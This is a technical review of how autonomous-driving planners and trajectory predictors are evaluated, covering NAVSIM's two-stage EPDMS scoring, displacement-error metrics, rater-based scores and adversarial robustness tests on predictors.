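Because the last step multiplies the two stage scores, the combined score is not a recovery rate. A policy that scores 0.9 in the first stage and 0.6 in the second in a scene gets 0.54 for that scene, and a policy that crashes in the first stage gets 0 however well it recovers in the second. As *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) explains, the scores are multiplied within each scene before averaging, so a reader can't calculate the overall score from the two stage averages.

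### Which displaced starts the test includes

The displaced positions lie around the human's endpoint on the grid mentioned earlier. They are 0.5 metres apart sideways, up to 2 metres each way, and 5 metres apart lengthwise. The rows run from the car's shortest stopping distance to the farthest point it could reach, assuming braking or acceleration of 4 m/s² for four seconds. A car travelling at 10 m/s could stop after 12.5 metres or get as far as 72 metres, so its grid has about a dozen rows of nine positions.

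Navhard has only about 12 rendered views for each real one, so the filters presumably remove most of these positions. Cao and colleagues remove starts where the car has already hit something, left the road, entered an oncoming lane or run a red light. They drop the whole scene if fewer than five starts remain. They also exclude recordings with lens flare, water on the camera or reflective wet roads, and scenes where the 3D model reproduces the images poorly.

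These filters remove many of the hardest recoveries. For example, navhard can't include a car with two wheels on the pavement. The test also covers wrong speeds poorly, because the past motion given to the policy must be within 1 m/s of the human's speed.

The team picked the 450 real views partly by hand and partly by looking for views where leading planners failed, but did not name those planners. If any of them are on the leaderboard, their scores may be too low, like PDM-Closed's on the hard nuPlan scenarios.

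### The EPDMS formula

Both stages use the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS:

EPDMS = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

Each part is between 0 and 1, and results are usually multiplied by 100. The first four multiply the rest, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero.

| Part | Weight | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | multiplier | The car causes no collision; some collisions earn half marks |
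| DAC, drivable area | multiplier | The car stays on lanes, junctions and parking areas |
| DDC, driving direction | multiplier | It covers under 2 m of oncoming lane in any one second; 2 to 6 m earns half marks |
| TLC, traffic lights | multiplier | No corner of the car enters an area closed by a red light |
| TTC, time to collision | 5 | The predicted time to a collision stays above a safety margin |
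| EP, progress | 5 | The car gets as far as a reference planner safely could |
| LK, lane keeping | 2 | It is never over 0.5 m from the lane centre for more than 2 s |
| HC, history comfort | 2 | The plan, joined to the past 1.5 s of motion, is smooth |
| EC, extended comfort | 2 | The plan agrees with the plan from the frame before or after |

Extended comfort compares the plans from two successive frames, so the real views come in pairs. *Efficient World-Model Planning via Physics-Guided Search Distillation* (2026) reports 225 such groups in navhard. Two plans are consistent if their typical differences stay within four limits, including 0.7 m/s² for acceleration and 0.1 rad/s for turning rate.

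The formula gives little weight to returning to the lane. Suppose a policy starts 1 metre off-centre, drives parallel to the lane for four seconds and does everything else perfectly. It loses only the lane-keeping points and scores 14/16, or 88 out of 100. A policy that returns smoothly over five seconds gets the same score, because it is still 68 centimetres off-centre after two seconds. A tester therefore needs to look at the planned paths as well to tell whether a policy is returning to the lane.

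### When the human broke the rule too

In the first stage, the software compares each part with the human's result:

- If the human scored 0 on a part, the policy gets 1 for it.
- Otherwise, the policy gets its own score.

Cao and colleagues give two examples. In one, a truck hid the traffic light and the log wrongly marked it red, so the human driver appeared to run a red light. In the other, the driver made a tight but safe turn close to a parked car and broke the time-to-collision limit. Without this rule, a policy that did the same would lose points for normal driving.

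However, the rule applies even when the policy's mistake is unlike the human's. If a map error briefly shows the human off the road, a policy that drives onto the pavement later in the same scene also gets full marks for staying on the road. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may hide important failures, since human driving isn't always safe.

The rule also treats similar manoeuvres differently. Suppose the human passes a parked lorry by driving in the oncoming lane for more than a second. At 8 m/s, the human travels over 6 metres in that lane in one second and scores 0, so a policy that does the same gets full marks. At 4 m/s, the human scores one half, so the exception doesn't apply and a policy that does the same loses half its score.

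None of this applies in the second stage, because no human drove from the displaced positions. *WA-JEPA* (2026) confirms that the software does not filter those scores. A wrongly marked red light can therefore lower a policy's score in the second stage when it would not have done so in the first.

### How few views decide the second stage

The weight of each displaced view before normalisation is

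w = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between the start of that view and the policy's endpoint from the first stage, and σ² is 0.1. The software divides each weight by the sum of all of them. The paper gives no unit for σ², but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeWAM*, report that the released code uses 0.1 square metres. Distances are therefore in metres. With three views at 0, 0.5 and 1 metre from the endpoint, the weights are:

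| Distance | Raw weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 | 77% |
| 0.5 m | 0.287 | 22% |
| 1 m | 0.007 | 0.5% |

If the policy scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0 from these views, its second-stage score is 0.78. If it had ended the first stage at the third position instead, the same three scores would give it 0.09.

This weighting suits the sideways spacing of half a metre, but it is very narrow for rows 5 metres apart. An endpoint halfway between two rows is at least 2.5 metres from every view, so the largest raw weight is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Dividing by the sum still produces usable weights, but they become so sensitive to the endpoint that a slight difference in braking can change which views determine the score. If the car stops 2.4 metres past one row and 2.6 metres short of the next, the nearer row gets 99.3 per cent of the weight. If it travels another 20 centimetres, the next row gets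 99.3 per cent.

According to Chen and colleagues, the code gives all views equal weight if the raw weights are so small that their sum rounds to zero. In double-precision arithmetic, this happens when every view is more than about 12 metres from the endpoint.

The score therefore often depends on one to three views out of an average of 12. Cao and colleagues intended the weighting to favour likely situations, so that a policy doesn't lose points for failing in places it would never reach. But it also means that a policy that ends the first stage close to the human driver's endpoint is hardly tested on large displacements. A view 2 metres to the side of the policy's endpoint has about two billionths of the weight of a view at that endpoint. To measure recovery from 2 metres, a tester should group the second-stage scores by displacement and report them without the weights.

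### Agreement with closed-loop simulation

Cao and colleagues compared their scores with eight-second closed-loop runs in nuPlan, using 244 real views and 4,164 displaced ones. They report results for 83 planners, although those listed in the text add up to 86. All belong to five families, such as variants of PDM-Closed or Urban Driver, so they are less varied than 83 unrelated planners would be.

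Across these planners, the two-stage score had an R² of 0.8 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.7 for scoring only one stage. R² is the share of the variation in closed-loop scores that a straight-line fit accounts for. Most of the improvement came from adding displaced starts, since a plain average over them gave 0.77, and the distance weighting added the other 0.03. The researchers chose the variance and the multiplication of the two stages after comparing alternatives on the same planners, so the agreement may be slightly lower for new planners.

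All the planners in this comparison received a map and the true positions of other road users, because nuPlan's simulator doesn't render camera views. The agreement therefore shows that a few displaced starts can stand in for a continuous simulation when perception is perfect, but not that a camera-based policy's score on rendered views predicts how it would drive in closed loop. The score used in the comparison left out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort, which nuPlan does not support in closed loop.

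Both simulations also use the same simple traffic model. In the second stage, the other vehicles strictly follow the centre of their lanes, so they don't swerve around a car drifting towards them. If this makes a policy look better or worse than it is, it may do so in both simulations, and the correlation would not reveal the error. Cao and colleagues do not claim any link to driving on real roads.

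The method saves computation, but how much depends on who runs the test. Navhard requires about 13 plans per scene, while an eight-second closed-loop run at ten plans per second requires 80. The scenes used for the comparison with nuPlan have more displaced views and require about 18. Preparing each scene also takes one to two hours, or 450 to 900 hours for a set the size of navhard. Developers who download the finished set skip this step. A tester with new logs has to do it, and could then also use the fitted 3D models to render a closed-loop test.

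### The leaderboard of March 2026

Cao and colleagues published the following scores for navhard. The last two columns show how two parts of the score changed from the first stage to the second.

| Planner | EPDMS | Drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 11.4 | 42.8 → 59.1 | 77.5 → 71.3 |
| Ego-history MLP | 14.1 | 55.7 → 51.9 | 81.2 → 77.1 |
| LTF | 25.1 | 79.5 → 70.2 | 84.1 → 85.1 |
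| LTFv6 | 31.9 | 86.6 → 75.5 | 84.4 → 89.5 |
| NavFormer | 34.1 | 92.4 → 81.0 | 83.8 → 90.1 |
| RAP | 39.6 | 94.4 → 83.8 | 83.8 → 86.8 |
| ZTRS | 48.1 | 97.5 → 90.4 | 66.6 → 63.5 |
| GuideFlow | 51.5 | 98.0 → 89.5 | 79.6 → 77.5 |
| SimScale | 53.2 | 99.1 → 94.2 | 69.6 → 75.8 |
| DrivoR | 54.5 | 98.2 → 91.6 | 75.4 → 75.7 |
| PDM-Closed | 56.6 | 98.8 → 90.6 | 100 → 100 |

PDM-Closed scores highest, but it receives a map and the true positions of other road users. DrivoR has the best score without this advantage. PDM-Closed's perfect progress score suggests that it is the reference planner for measuring progress.

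Several parts of the score rise from the first stage to the second, although the paper describes a general drop. The constant-velocity planner, which continues at its current speed, stays on the road much more often in the second stage, probably because many first-stage scenes begin just before a turn and the road ahead is straighter four seconds later. Progress rises for six planners, perhaps because it is measured relative to a reference planner that also starts from the displaced position. ZTRS's extended comfort score rises from 44 to 66.

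The second stage therefore differs from the first in more than displacement. It takes place four seconds later, after the traffic has moved, and it drops the exception for human violations. To isolate the effect of displacement, a tester could compare the displaced views with a view rendered from the human's own endpoint at the same moment.

Newer results come from developers' own tests. Chen and colleagues report 50.6 for their planner CodeWAM, and 56.7 for DrivoR with an added step that favours plans consistent with the previous one. The DrivoR score is 0.1 above PDM-Closed's, but this lead means little because the same paper gives LTF 23.1, 2 points below its leaderboard score of 25.1. Cao and colleagues discourage self-reported scores because of such differences.

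The leading planners also use the scoring rules to choose their plans. DrivoR, described in *Driving on Registers* (2026), predicts parts of the benchmark score for each candidate path and picks the best. Its developers checked their weights for these predictions on a smaller NAVSIM v2 set. Chen and colleagues measured how much this selection matters by giving DrivoR's scoring step random subsets of its 64 candidates. The score rose from 40.0 with one candidate, which left no choice, to 54.6 with all 64.

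Choosing a path that avoids collisions and stays on the road is good driving, so much of this gain may be real. But some of it may come from details of the scoring, such as the half-metre lane-keeping limit. A tester could check by scoring the same plans with different limits, or with the recovery criteria from the previous section.

### Rendering errors and displacement

To separate rendering errors from poor recovery, Cao and colleagues compared the three kinds of input from the earlier image check. They used LTF, a camera-based planner trained only on real images. They measured perception accuracy as the percentage overlap between LTF's map of the road, walkways and vehicles and the true map.

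| Images | Position | Perception accuracy | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Recorded | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered | Recorded | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered | Displaced | 36.9 | 44.2 |

These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text describes perception accuracy falling from 46.0 to 37.6 between the two stages, but both values are from the recorded position.

Switching to rendered images lowered LTF's driving score by only 1.3 points, although its perception got noticeably worse. Moving to the displaced views lowered the score by another 16.8 points, while perception hardly changed. This is good evidence that rendering errors don't cause most of LTF's decline. It covers only one planner, though, and the NeuroNCAP results showed that rendering can affect one planner more than another. The perception measure could also miss a lane edge half a metre out of place.

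The 16.8 points don't all come from LTF's inability to recover, because the second stage is also harder for PDM-Closed, which needs no images and didn't learn by copying humans. PDM-Closed's drivable-area score falls by 8.2 points between the stages, almost as much as LTF's 9.3. On time to collision, PDM-Closed loses 6.9 points and LTF loses 19.5, so LTF's own weakness is mainly in how close it comes to other road users.

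### Scores that depend on the software

The benchmark version can change the results. NAVSIM's April 2025 documentation, *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)*, describes displaced views generated from three-second plans, while the later paper uses four-second plans. *WA-JEPA* also mentions a corrected version of the code that recalculates the score after applying the human filter. Scores from before and after such changes aren't directly comparable.

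Even the same version can give different results on different computers. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that drives straight ahead and ignores all other road users. In single-stage scoring on 12,146 recorded scenes from another NAVSIM test set, it got 79.6, compared with 74.0 for the human drivers' paths and 67.1 for PDM-Closed.

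The cause was a numerical error in how the software estimates speeds from a plan's waypoints before simulating it. With one combination of software libraries, this calculation became unstable, and the simulated car ended up kilometres from the road. The same thing happened to the human's path, so the human scored 0 for staying on the road, driving in the right direction and keeping to the lane. The human filter then gave every policy full marks on those three measures in nearly every scene. When Wei and colleagues calculated the motion directly from the waypoints, the human scored 88.9 and the policy that ignored traffic scored 13.3.

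The error has the opposite effect in the two-stage test. Wei and colleagues rescored a published set of navhard plans and got 41.74 with one combination of libraries, matching the reported 41.7, but 0.0 with the other. The second stage has no human path to trigger the exception, so the simulated cars probably failed.

A tester can catch this kind of error by first using the recorded scenes to score the human's path and a policy that ignores traffic. If the policy scores higher than the human, the software needs fixing before any other result can be trusted. The tester should then rescore a published set of navhard plans and check that the result matches the published one. Reports should include the NAVSIM version, the library versions and how often the human filter changed a score.

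## Scoring predictions of future motion against logs

A prediction test needs only the log, while a recovery test needs a displaced car, a new view of the road and usually a simulator. The prediction test is quick and easy to repeat, but it compares the model's prediction only with the recorded future, which is one of many that could have followed.

### Two tasks that share the same measures

A predictor estimates where other road users will go, and a planner chooses where the ego vehicle should go. If a cyclist might turn left or carry straight on, a good predictor outputs both possibilities with a probability for each. A planner has to choose one path, which can be good even if the human driver chose another. ChauffeurNet's M4, for example, drove better than M0 although its paths were further from the human driver's.

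Planners usually receive a route command such as "turn left", but a predictor doesn't know where the other drivers are going, so the same error in metres doesn't mean the same skill in both tasks. Some studies also mix the two tasks. For example, *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses prediction models to forecast the motion of the recording car itself, so readers should check whose motion a score describes.

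### The measures

Let pₜ be the recorded position at waypoint t and p̂ₜ the predicted one, with T waypoints in all. The average and final displacement errors are

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

FDE = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖

If the errors at three waypoints are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 metres, the ADE is 0.6 metres and the FDE is 1.1.

Many models give several guesses. The best-of-k versions, minADE and minFDE, score k guesses and keep the lowest error. The miss rate is the share of cases in which even the best guess ends too far from the recorded position, often defined as more than 2 metres away.

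None of these measures uses the probabilities that a model gives to its guesses. One that does is

brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the prediction with the lowest final error. The penalty is 0 when p = 1 and 1 when p = 0.

### A car that will pass left or right

Suppose a car is equally likely to pass 3 metres to the left or 3 metres to the right of an obstacle, and the last waypoint is level with the obstacle. A model that predicts the left path has no error at that waypoint half the time and an error of 6 metres the other half.

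| Prediction | Expected FDE | Misses at 2 m | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left side only | 3 m | 50% | 18 m² |
| Middle, into the obstacle | 3 m | 100% | 9 m² |
| Both sides, best of two | 0 m | 0% | 0 m² |

FDE does not distinguish between passing the obstacle and hitting it. When both sides are equally likely, every point on the line between them has an expected error of 3 metres. If the chance of passing on the left rises to 60 per cent, the expected error falls to 2.4 metres for the left side and stays at 3 for the middle, so a model then scores better by choosing the likelier side.

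The single prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible positions. Suppose a car has a 60% chance of passing 3 metres to the left of an obstacle's centre and a 40% chance of passing 3 metres to the right. The best-scoring prediction is then 0.6 metres left of the centre. A network that can give only one answer, and is trained to minimise squared error, likewise learns to aim between the two safe paths.

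The miss rate favours committing to one side, but it treats an error of 2.1 metres the same as one of 30. Best-of-k scores reward variety but don't penalise useless guesses. A model with six guesses could predict one path around each side of the obstacle and four into a building without worsening its score. Roelofs and colleagues note that training for such scores can also lead a model to use several guesses on one manoeuvre at different speeds and leave out another manoeuvre.

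A best-of-two score of zero is useful for judging a predictor, since a planner can keep clear of both predicted paths. It is little help in judging a policy that has to drive, because the scoring software picks the better guess after the outcome is known.

If a car is equally likely to go left or right, brier-minFDE adds a penalty of 0.25 when a model assigns 50 per cent to each. Assigning 90 per cent to the left adds 0.01 if the car goes left and 0.81 if it goes right, an average of 0.41, so the true probabilities score better. With three or more possibilities, the score slightly favours overconfidence. If the true chances are 50, 25 and 25 per cent, a model gets its best expected score by assigning 60, 20 and 20.

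Even plain ADE is ambiguous when a model predicts several possible futures. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* averages the error over 100 sampled futures. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2021) scores one model on its most probable prediction, but scores two others, which give no probabilities, on the prediction closest to the recorded future. If a model considers passing the obstacle on either side equally likely, its expected error is 3 metres when scored on the average or the most probable prediction, and zero when scored on the closest.

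### What the main benchmarks measure

Three public benchmarks supply many of the published prediction scores:

| Benchmark | Past shown | Future to predict | Guesses | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion | about 1 s | 8 s | 6 | Soft mAP |
| Argoverse 2 | 5 s | 6 s | 6 | brier-minFDE |
| nuScenes | 2 s | 6 s | up to 25 | Usually minADE over the top 5 |

Mean average precision (mAP) uses the model's confidence in each guess. Waymo's software counts a guess as a hit if it ends within a certain distance of the recorded position, which depends on speed. It calculates precision separately for straight driving, left turns and other kinds of path, then averages the results, so turns count as much as straight driving, which is far more common. Waymo ranked models by ordinary mAP, which penalises a second correct guess, before switching to soft mAP, which does not. Organisers revise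 their rules, so readers should check which ones applied when a model was scored.

Errors from different benchmarks are not comparable. In Roelofs and colleagues' tests on Waymo data, the predictor Wayformer has a minADE of 0.39 metres for the recording car. This figure is for the best of six guesses, averaged over horizons of 3, 5 and 8 seconds. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports an ADE of 2.69 metres for the predictor Trajectron++ on nuScenes, based on its most probable guess over 6 seconds. Much of this gap may come from differences in how many guesses are scored and which vehicle is predicted.

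### Predicting road users separately or together

When two cars approach a gap wide enough for only one, either car A goes first and B waits, or B goes first and A waits. A model that predicts each car separately gives each one two guesses, "go" and "wait". One guess for each car is right in either case, so both cars get a perfect best-of-two score. But the predictions don't specify which guesses belong together, so a planner might prepare for both cars going at once.

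A joint prediction describes the whole scene in each guess, for example "car A goes and car B waits". The scoring software picks the best guess for the whole scene, not for each car. This is harder because six guesses per car give 36 combinations for two cars, while six joint guesses cover only six. Waymo and Argoverse 2 have separate tests for joint prediction.

Roelofs and colleagues trained both versions of the SceneTransformer predictor on all road users and scored them only on the recording car. The separate version had a minADE of 0.31 metres and the joint version 0.49. The higher error does not make the joint version worse for planning, because its six predictions had to cover the behaviour of everyone in the scene, while the score counted only one car. If planning depends on who will give way to whom, the tester should use a joint score.

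### Human ratings instead of one recorded future

In 2025 Waymo released a dataset that gives planners more than one acceptable answer. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe 4,021 20-second segments with images from eight cameras, a route command and the car's past motion. They searched for rare situations such as roadworks, animals on the road and cyclists losing control. From a sample of 6.4 million miles, software and then human reviewers kept about 0.03 per cent. The recordings mix manual and automated driving, so the recorded path is not always a human's.

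The ratings are meant to avoid the problems of two other kinds of score. Scores based on distance from the recorded path penalise other good choices. Rule-based scores such as NAVSIM's need the positions of all obstacles, which are hard to track for something like a flock of birds, and they penalise a car for leaving the road even when that is the safest option.

For each scene, the rating works as follows:

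1. A rater finds the moment when the critical event becomes visible and the car has begun to respond.
2. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds.
3. Software groups these by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and usually keeps fewer than 12 varied ones.
4. Raters choose three, including at least one that they consider appropriate.
5. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more if a path has several faults.

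Under these rules, a path whose only fault is a near miss would still score 8, above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe path. Raters also judge the paths against the recorded motion of other road users, as in log replay.

The Rater Feedback Score compares a policy's plan with the three rated paths after three and five seconds. Its value for one rated path at one of these times is

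s · 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

Here s is the path's rating, and m is the larger of the sideways and lengthwise errors after each is divided by its limit. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, the limits are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. They fall to half these values at low speed. The software takes the highest value among the three paths, averages over the two times, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

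Suppose a path is rated 10, and a plan stays within its limits for the first three seconds but is 2.7 metres to the side of it at five seconds. Then m is 1.5 and the value falls to 10 · 0.1^0.5 ≈ 3.2. If the other two rated paths are far away, the score is the average of 10 and 3.2, or 6.6.

This solves the obstacle problem if raters gave full marks to passing on either side, because a plan for either side then scores 10. A plan that heads for the obstacle and is 3 metres from both paths at both times scores 1.1, which the software raises to 4.

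Because of that floor, a plan that turns the wrong way gets the same score, 4, as a reasonable plan that resembles none of the three paths. An average of 8 could come from a policy that scores 9 in four scenes out of five and 4 in the fifth. Poutine, the best of the submissions that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, scored 7.99.

Across 19 submissions, a better ADE corresponded only roughly to a better rating. WayNet had one of the best ADEs, at 2.8 metres, but most other models had higher ratings. HMVLM had a worse ADE than many submissions but ranked near the top on ratings. This shows that the two measures differ, but not that the ratings are a better guide to driving. The main quantitative evidence for the ratings is that a model's score rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as the team added suitable training data, more cameras and the option of sampling several answers. These changes ought to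 improve driving, but nobody tested this by letting the models drive, because realistic sensor simulation was too expensive.

Poutine also used the rating formula as its training reward. AutoVLA, which used ADE as its reward, scored 7.56. The two models also trained on different data, so the choice of reward may not explain the whole gap between their scores.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a later dataset from Germany that also scores five-second plans against several manoeuvres. Guan and colleagues see a broader move towards measures based on human preferences, and consider displacement errors alone limited evidence of safe driving.

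### When the recorded future is still the right answer

A tester can also change a predictor's input and see how much the prediction changes. Such tests resemble recovery tests, but the model doesn't drive afterwards. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) found 17 papers that evaluated or improved the robustness of predictors, mostly using ADE and FDE. Those measures make sense only if the recorded future is still a good prediction for the changed input.

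| Change to the input | Is the recorded future still valid? | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a road user who influenced nobody | Yes | Change in error for each scene |
| Shift past positions by less than the tracking error | Yes | Change in error for each scene |
| Add a swerve or sudden braking to the past | Only if it is still a likely continuation | Change in the prediction, judged against what is plausible |
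| Remove a relevant road user or bend the road | No | Collisions or driving off the road |

### Removing irrelevant road users

Roelofs and colleagues designed their test so that the recorded future would remain valid after they removed road users from a scene. Five people looked at each Waymo scene and marked every road user who might have influenced the recording car. The team kept anyone whom at least one person had marked, an average of 13 per cent of road users, then removed the rest and ran the predictors again.

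The average error changed little. For the predictor MultiPath++, minADE rose by 5 per cent, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But errors rose in some scenes and fell in others, so the changes largely cancelled out. The average absolute change per scene was 0.141 metres, or 37.5 per cent of the original error. Across the six models tested, this percentage ranged from 25 to 38. In a few scenes the change exceeded 1 metre, and in one example the model stopped predicting the right turn that the car went on to make.

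Reporting only the average before and after would miss most of this. Roelofs and colleagues also compared the two sets of predictions directly, measuring how much they overlapped on the road. This comparison doesn't use the recorded future, so it avoids the problem that a changed prediction may be just as reasonable as the old one.

Reliance on irrelevant road users explains only part of the changes. Removing most of the people and vehicles also leaves an unusually empty scene, which may be rare in the models' training data. When only as many irrelevant road users were removed as there were relevant ones, the average change across models fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. Removing the relevant ones produced an average change of 0.145 metres.

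The labels can also miss cars that affect what happens later. In a queue of five cars, the raters only had to mark the one directly ahead of the recording car. If the car at the front of the queue brakes, the whole queue may have to stop a few seconds later. Deleting that front car leaves the recorded future unchanged but removes the evidence that would have let a model predict it.

### Altering a vehicle's past

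Zhang and colleagues searched for small changes to a vehicle's past positions that would make the prediction of its future motion as wrong as possible. They imagined an attacker who drives near a self-driving car along a path designed to mislead it. No position could move by more than 1 metre, and speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration had to stay within three standard deviations of the average in the dataset. They tested three predictors on 100 scenes from each of three datasets.

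On average, the attacks raised the average displacement error (ADE) by 167 per cent and the final displacement error (FDE) by 150 per cent. In 62 per cent of the attacks, the prediction moved by more than half a lane width on average. On the Apolloscape dataset, changes of up to 1 metre raised ADE by 239 per cent, and changes of up to 0.2 metres raised it by 86 per cent.

The most accurate model on normal data was not the most robust. On Apolloscape, the attack raised the ADE of Trajectron++ from 1.31 to 7.11 metres, and that of FQA, a simpler model, from 2.37 to 5.64 metres. FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier ones have little effect. It is more robust partly because it makes little use of information that makes Trajectron++ more accurate in normal traffic.

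The direction of an error can matter more than its size. In one case, the altered path made a car that was driving straight appear to be changing lanes. The prediction moved 1.27 metres to the left on average, and the self-driving car's planning rules then required braking at 12 m/s², harder than most cars can brake. The same error to the right might have had no effect. ADE would be the same for both, so Zhang and colleagues also measured errors to the left, right, front and rear separately.

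The predictions were scored against the original future, which is questionable after a change of up to 1 metre. *Stay on Track* (2023) points out that if a vehicle swerves within its lane, predicting that it will enter the opposite lane may be reasonable. A model that takes the swerve into account then scores worse than one that doesn't.

The altered past may also be impossible to drive. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* applied Zhang and colleagues' method to Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator. The ADE rose from 0.12 to 3.07 metres, but the altered paths had an average acceleration of 49 m/s², about five times that of gravity. The ADE was 1.03 metres when the attack changed acceleration and steering within realistic limits, and 0.25 metres when the altered past also had to lead into a drivable future close to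 the original turn.

Most of the error in that test therefore came from motion that no car could produce, but the same may not be true of the original results. The simulator data has a position every 0.1 seconds, compared with every 0.2 or 0.5 seconds in the original datasets. Shifting a single position by 0.2 metres changes the calculated acceleration by 40 m/s² at intervals of 0.1 seconds, but by only 1.6 m/s² at intervals of 0.5 seconds. A limit in metres that is harmless in one dataset can therefore allow impossible accelerations in another, so testers should check the accelerations it implies.

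### Bending the road

Bahari and colleagues changed the map instead. Starting 5 metres ahead of the vehicle, they added a single bend, a double bend or a series of ripples to the road. They left the shape of the past path alone, but slowed the vehicle if it was going too fast for the new road. The highest speed they allowed was

v = √(μgR)

Here μ is the friction coefficient, set to 0.7, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and R is the radius of the tightest bend. For a radius of 20 metres, the limit is 11.7 m/s.

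The recorded future now leads off the road, so distance from it means nothing. Bahari and colleagues counted the scenes in which the prediction left the road at any point:

| Model | Original roads | Altered roads |
|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% |

The rule-based model stayed on the road in practically every scene, which is good evidence that the altered roads were drivable. The software tried many bends in each scene and kept the worst, so each percentage is the share of scenes in which a model failed on at least one bend, not its failure rate on ordinary bends. For LaneGCN that share was 66 per cent, or 40 per cent when the software used only single bends.

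The unchanged past also makes the test harder than real driving in one respect. A driver who is 5 metres from a sharp bend has usually started to brake or steer, and this would appear in the model's input. However, the team found similar roads on maps of real cities and showed that a predictor failed there too.

This weakness can be at least partly corrected. Further training on altered roads reduced the number of scenes with an off-road prediction by about 30 per cent, without reducing accuracy on the original roads. *Stay on Track* predicts motion relative to the lane instead of in fixed coordinates, and reports over 90 per cent fewer off-road predictions on this test. A tester should still check that such a model can predict the motion of a driver who leaves the lane.

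### Similar accuracy, different robustness?

In a May 2026 study, *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues applied this kind of test to planning. They trained three models to predict the ego vehicle's path at junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. The first was a simple network and the second was a transformer. The third had the same design as the first but was trained partly to produce paths that a separate network could not distinguish from human ones. All three received the same 97 numbers describing the car, the lane and up to ten nearby road users. The models ran live in a test car but did not control it.

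Without interference, every model had an ADE below 0.07 (presumably metres) at every junction. The team then searched for the most harmful change that moved each of the 97 numbers by at most 0.05. The table shows the final error in metres:

| Model | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 5.3 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Transformer | 6.8 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| Adversarially trained network | 5.8 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

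Accuracy on normal inputs clearly did not indicate that errors would be this large. The evidence that some models are more robust than others is weaker. A different model did best at each junction, and the models' average errors over the three junctions are almost identical, at 6.4, 6.3 and 6.4 metres. The paper's text describes the simple network as the most affected, but the table shows this only at the second junction, and by a small margin.

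The size of the changes is also hard to interpret, because a change of 0.05 has a different effect on each quantity. It shifts a position by 5 centimetres and a speed by a negligible 0.05 m/s. If lane curvature is measured in the usual unit, 1/m, the same change turns a straight lane into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. A car following this bend at 10 m/s would be about 9 metres to the side after two seconds. Some of the errors in the table may therefore come from reasonable predictions based on a false description of the road, for which the recorded path is no longer the right answer.

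Mohan and colleagues also changed the codes for road user types and the markers for empty places in the list, where a change of 0.05 has no physical meaning. They plan to test each kind of input separately. Until then, scaling each change to the error of the sensor that supplies the number would make the test more realistic.

### Does better prediction lead to better driving?

A predictor is useful only if it helps a car drive. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested how eight predictors affect driving by connecting them to two planners in SUMMIT, a simulator with dense traffic. The predictors ranged from a rule that every road user keeps a constant velocity to neural networks with access to the map. The RVO planner only avoids collisions with the predicted paths, while DESPOT accounts for uncertainty and how other road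 users might respond.

The team first measured each predictor's ADE on recorded data from the same simulator, so a difference between simulated and real traffic cannot explain the results. They then ran 50 scenarios with each predictor and combined safety, speed and comfort into one driving score. The safety part measured how often the car came within 1 metre of another road user.

Average displacement error (ADE) on the recorded data had no significant correlation with the driving score. The DESPOT planner appeared to drive better with less accurate predictors, though the team rejected this as implausible. ADE calculated from the best of six predictions correlated somewhat better with the driving score, but not reliably.

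The team then measured ADE while the car was driving, and this correlated strongly with the driving score because the predictor influences the traffic it has to predict. If it wrongly predicts that a car will pull out, the planner brakes and the drivers behind respond. A recording contains none of these responses. Tran and colleagues estimate that this effect accounts for 77 per cent of the mismatch between accuracy on recordings and driving performance with the RVO planner, and 70 per cent with the DESPOT planner. These shares overlap with those of other causes, since using several predictions also closed 70 per cent of the gap with RVO.

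Computation speed also mattered. The table shows driving scores with DESPOT at different planning rates. Higher scores are better, and a lower planning rate gives the planner more time for each decision.

| Predictor | Time per prediction | 30 plans per second | 3 per second | 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
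| LSTM (a small network) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (a transformer) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

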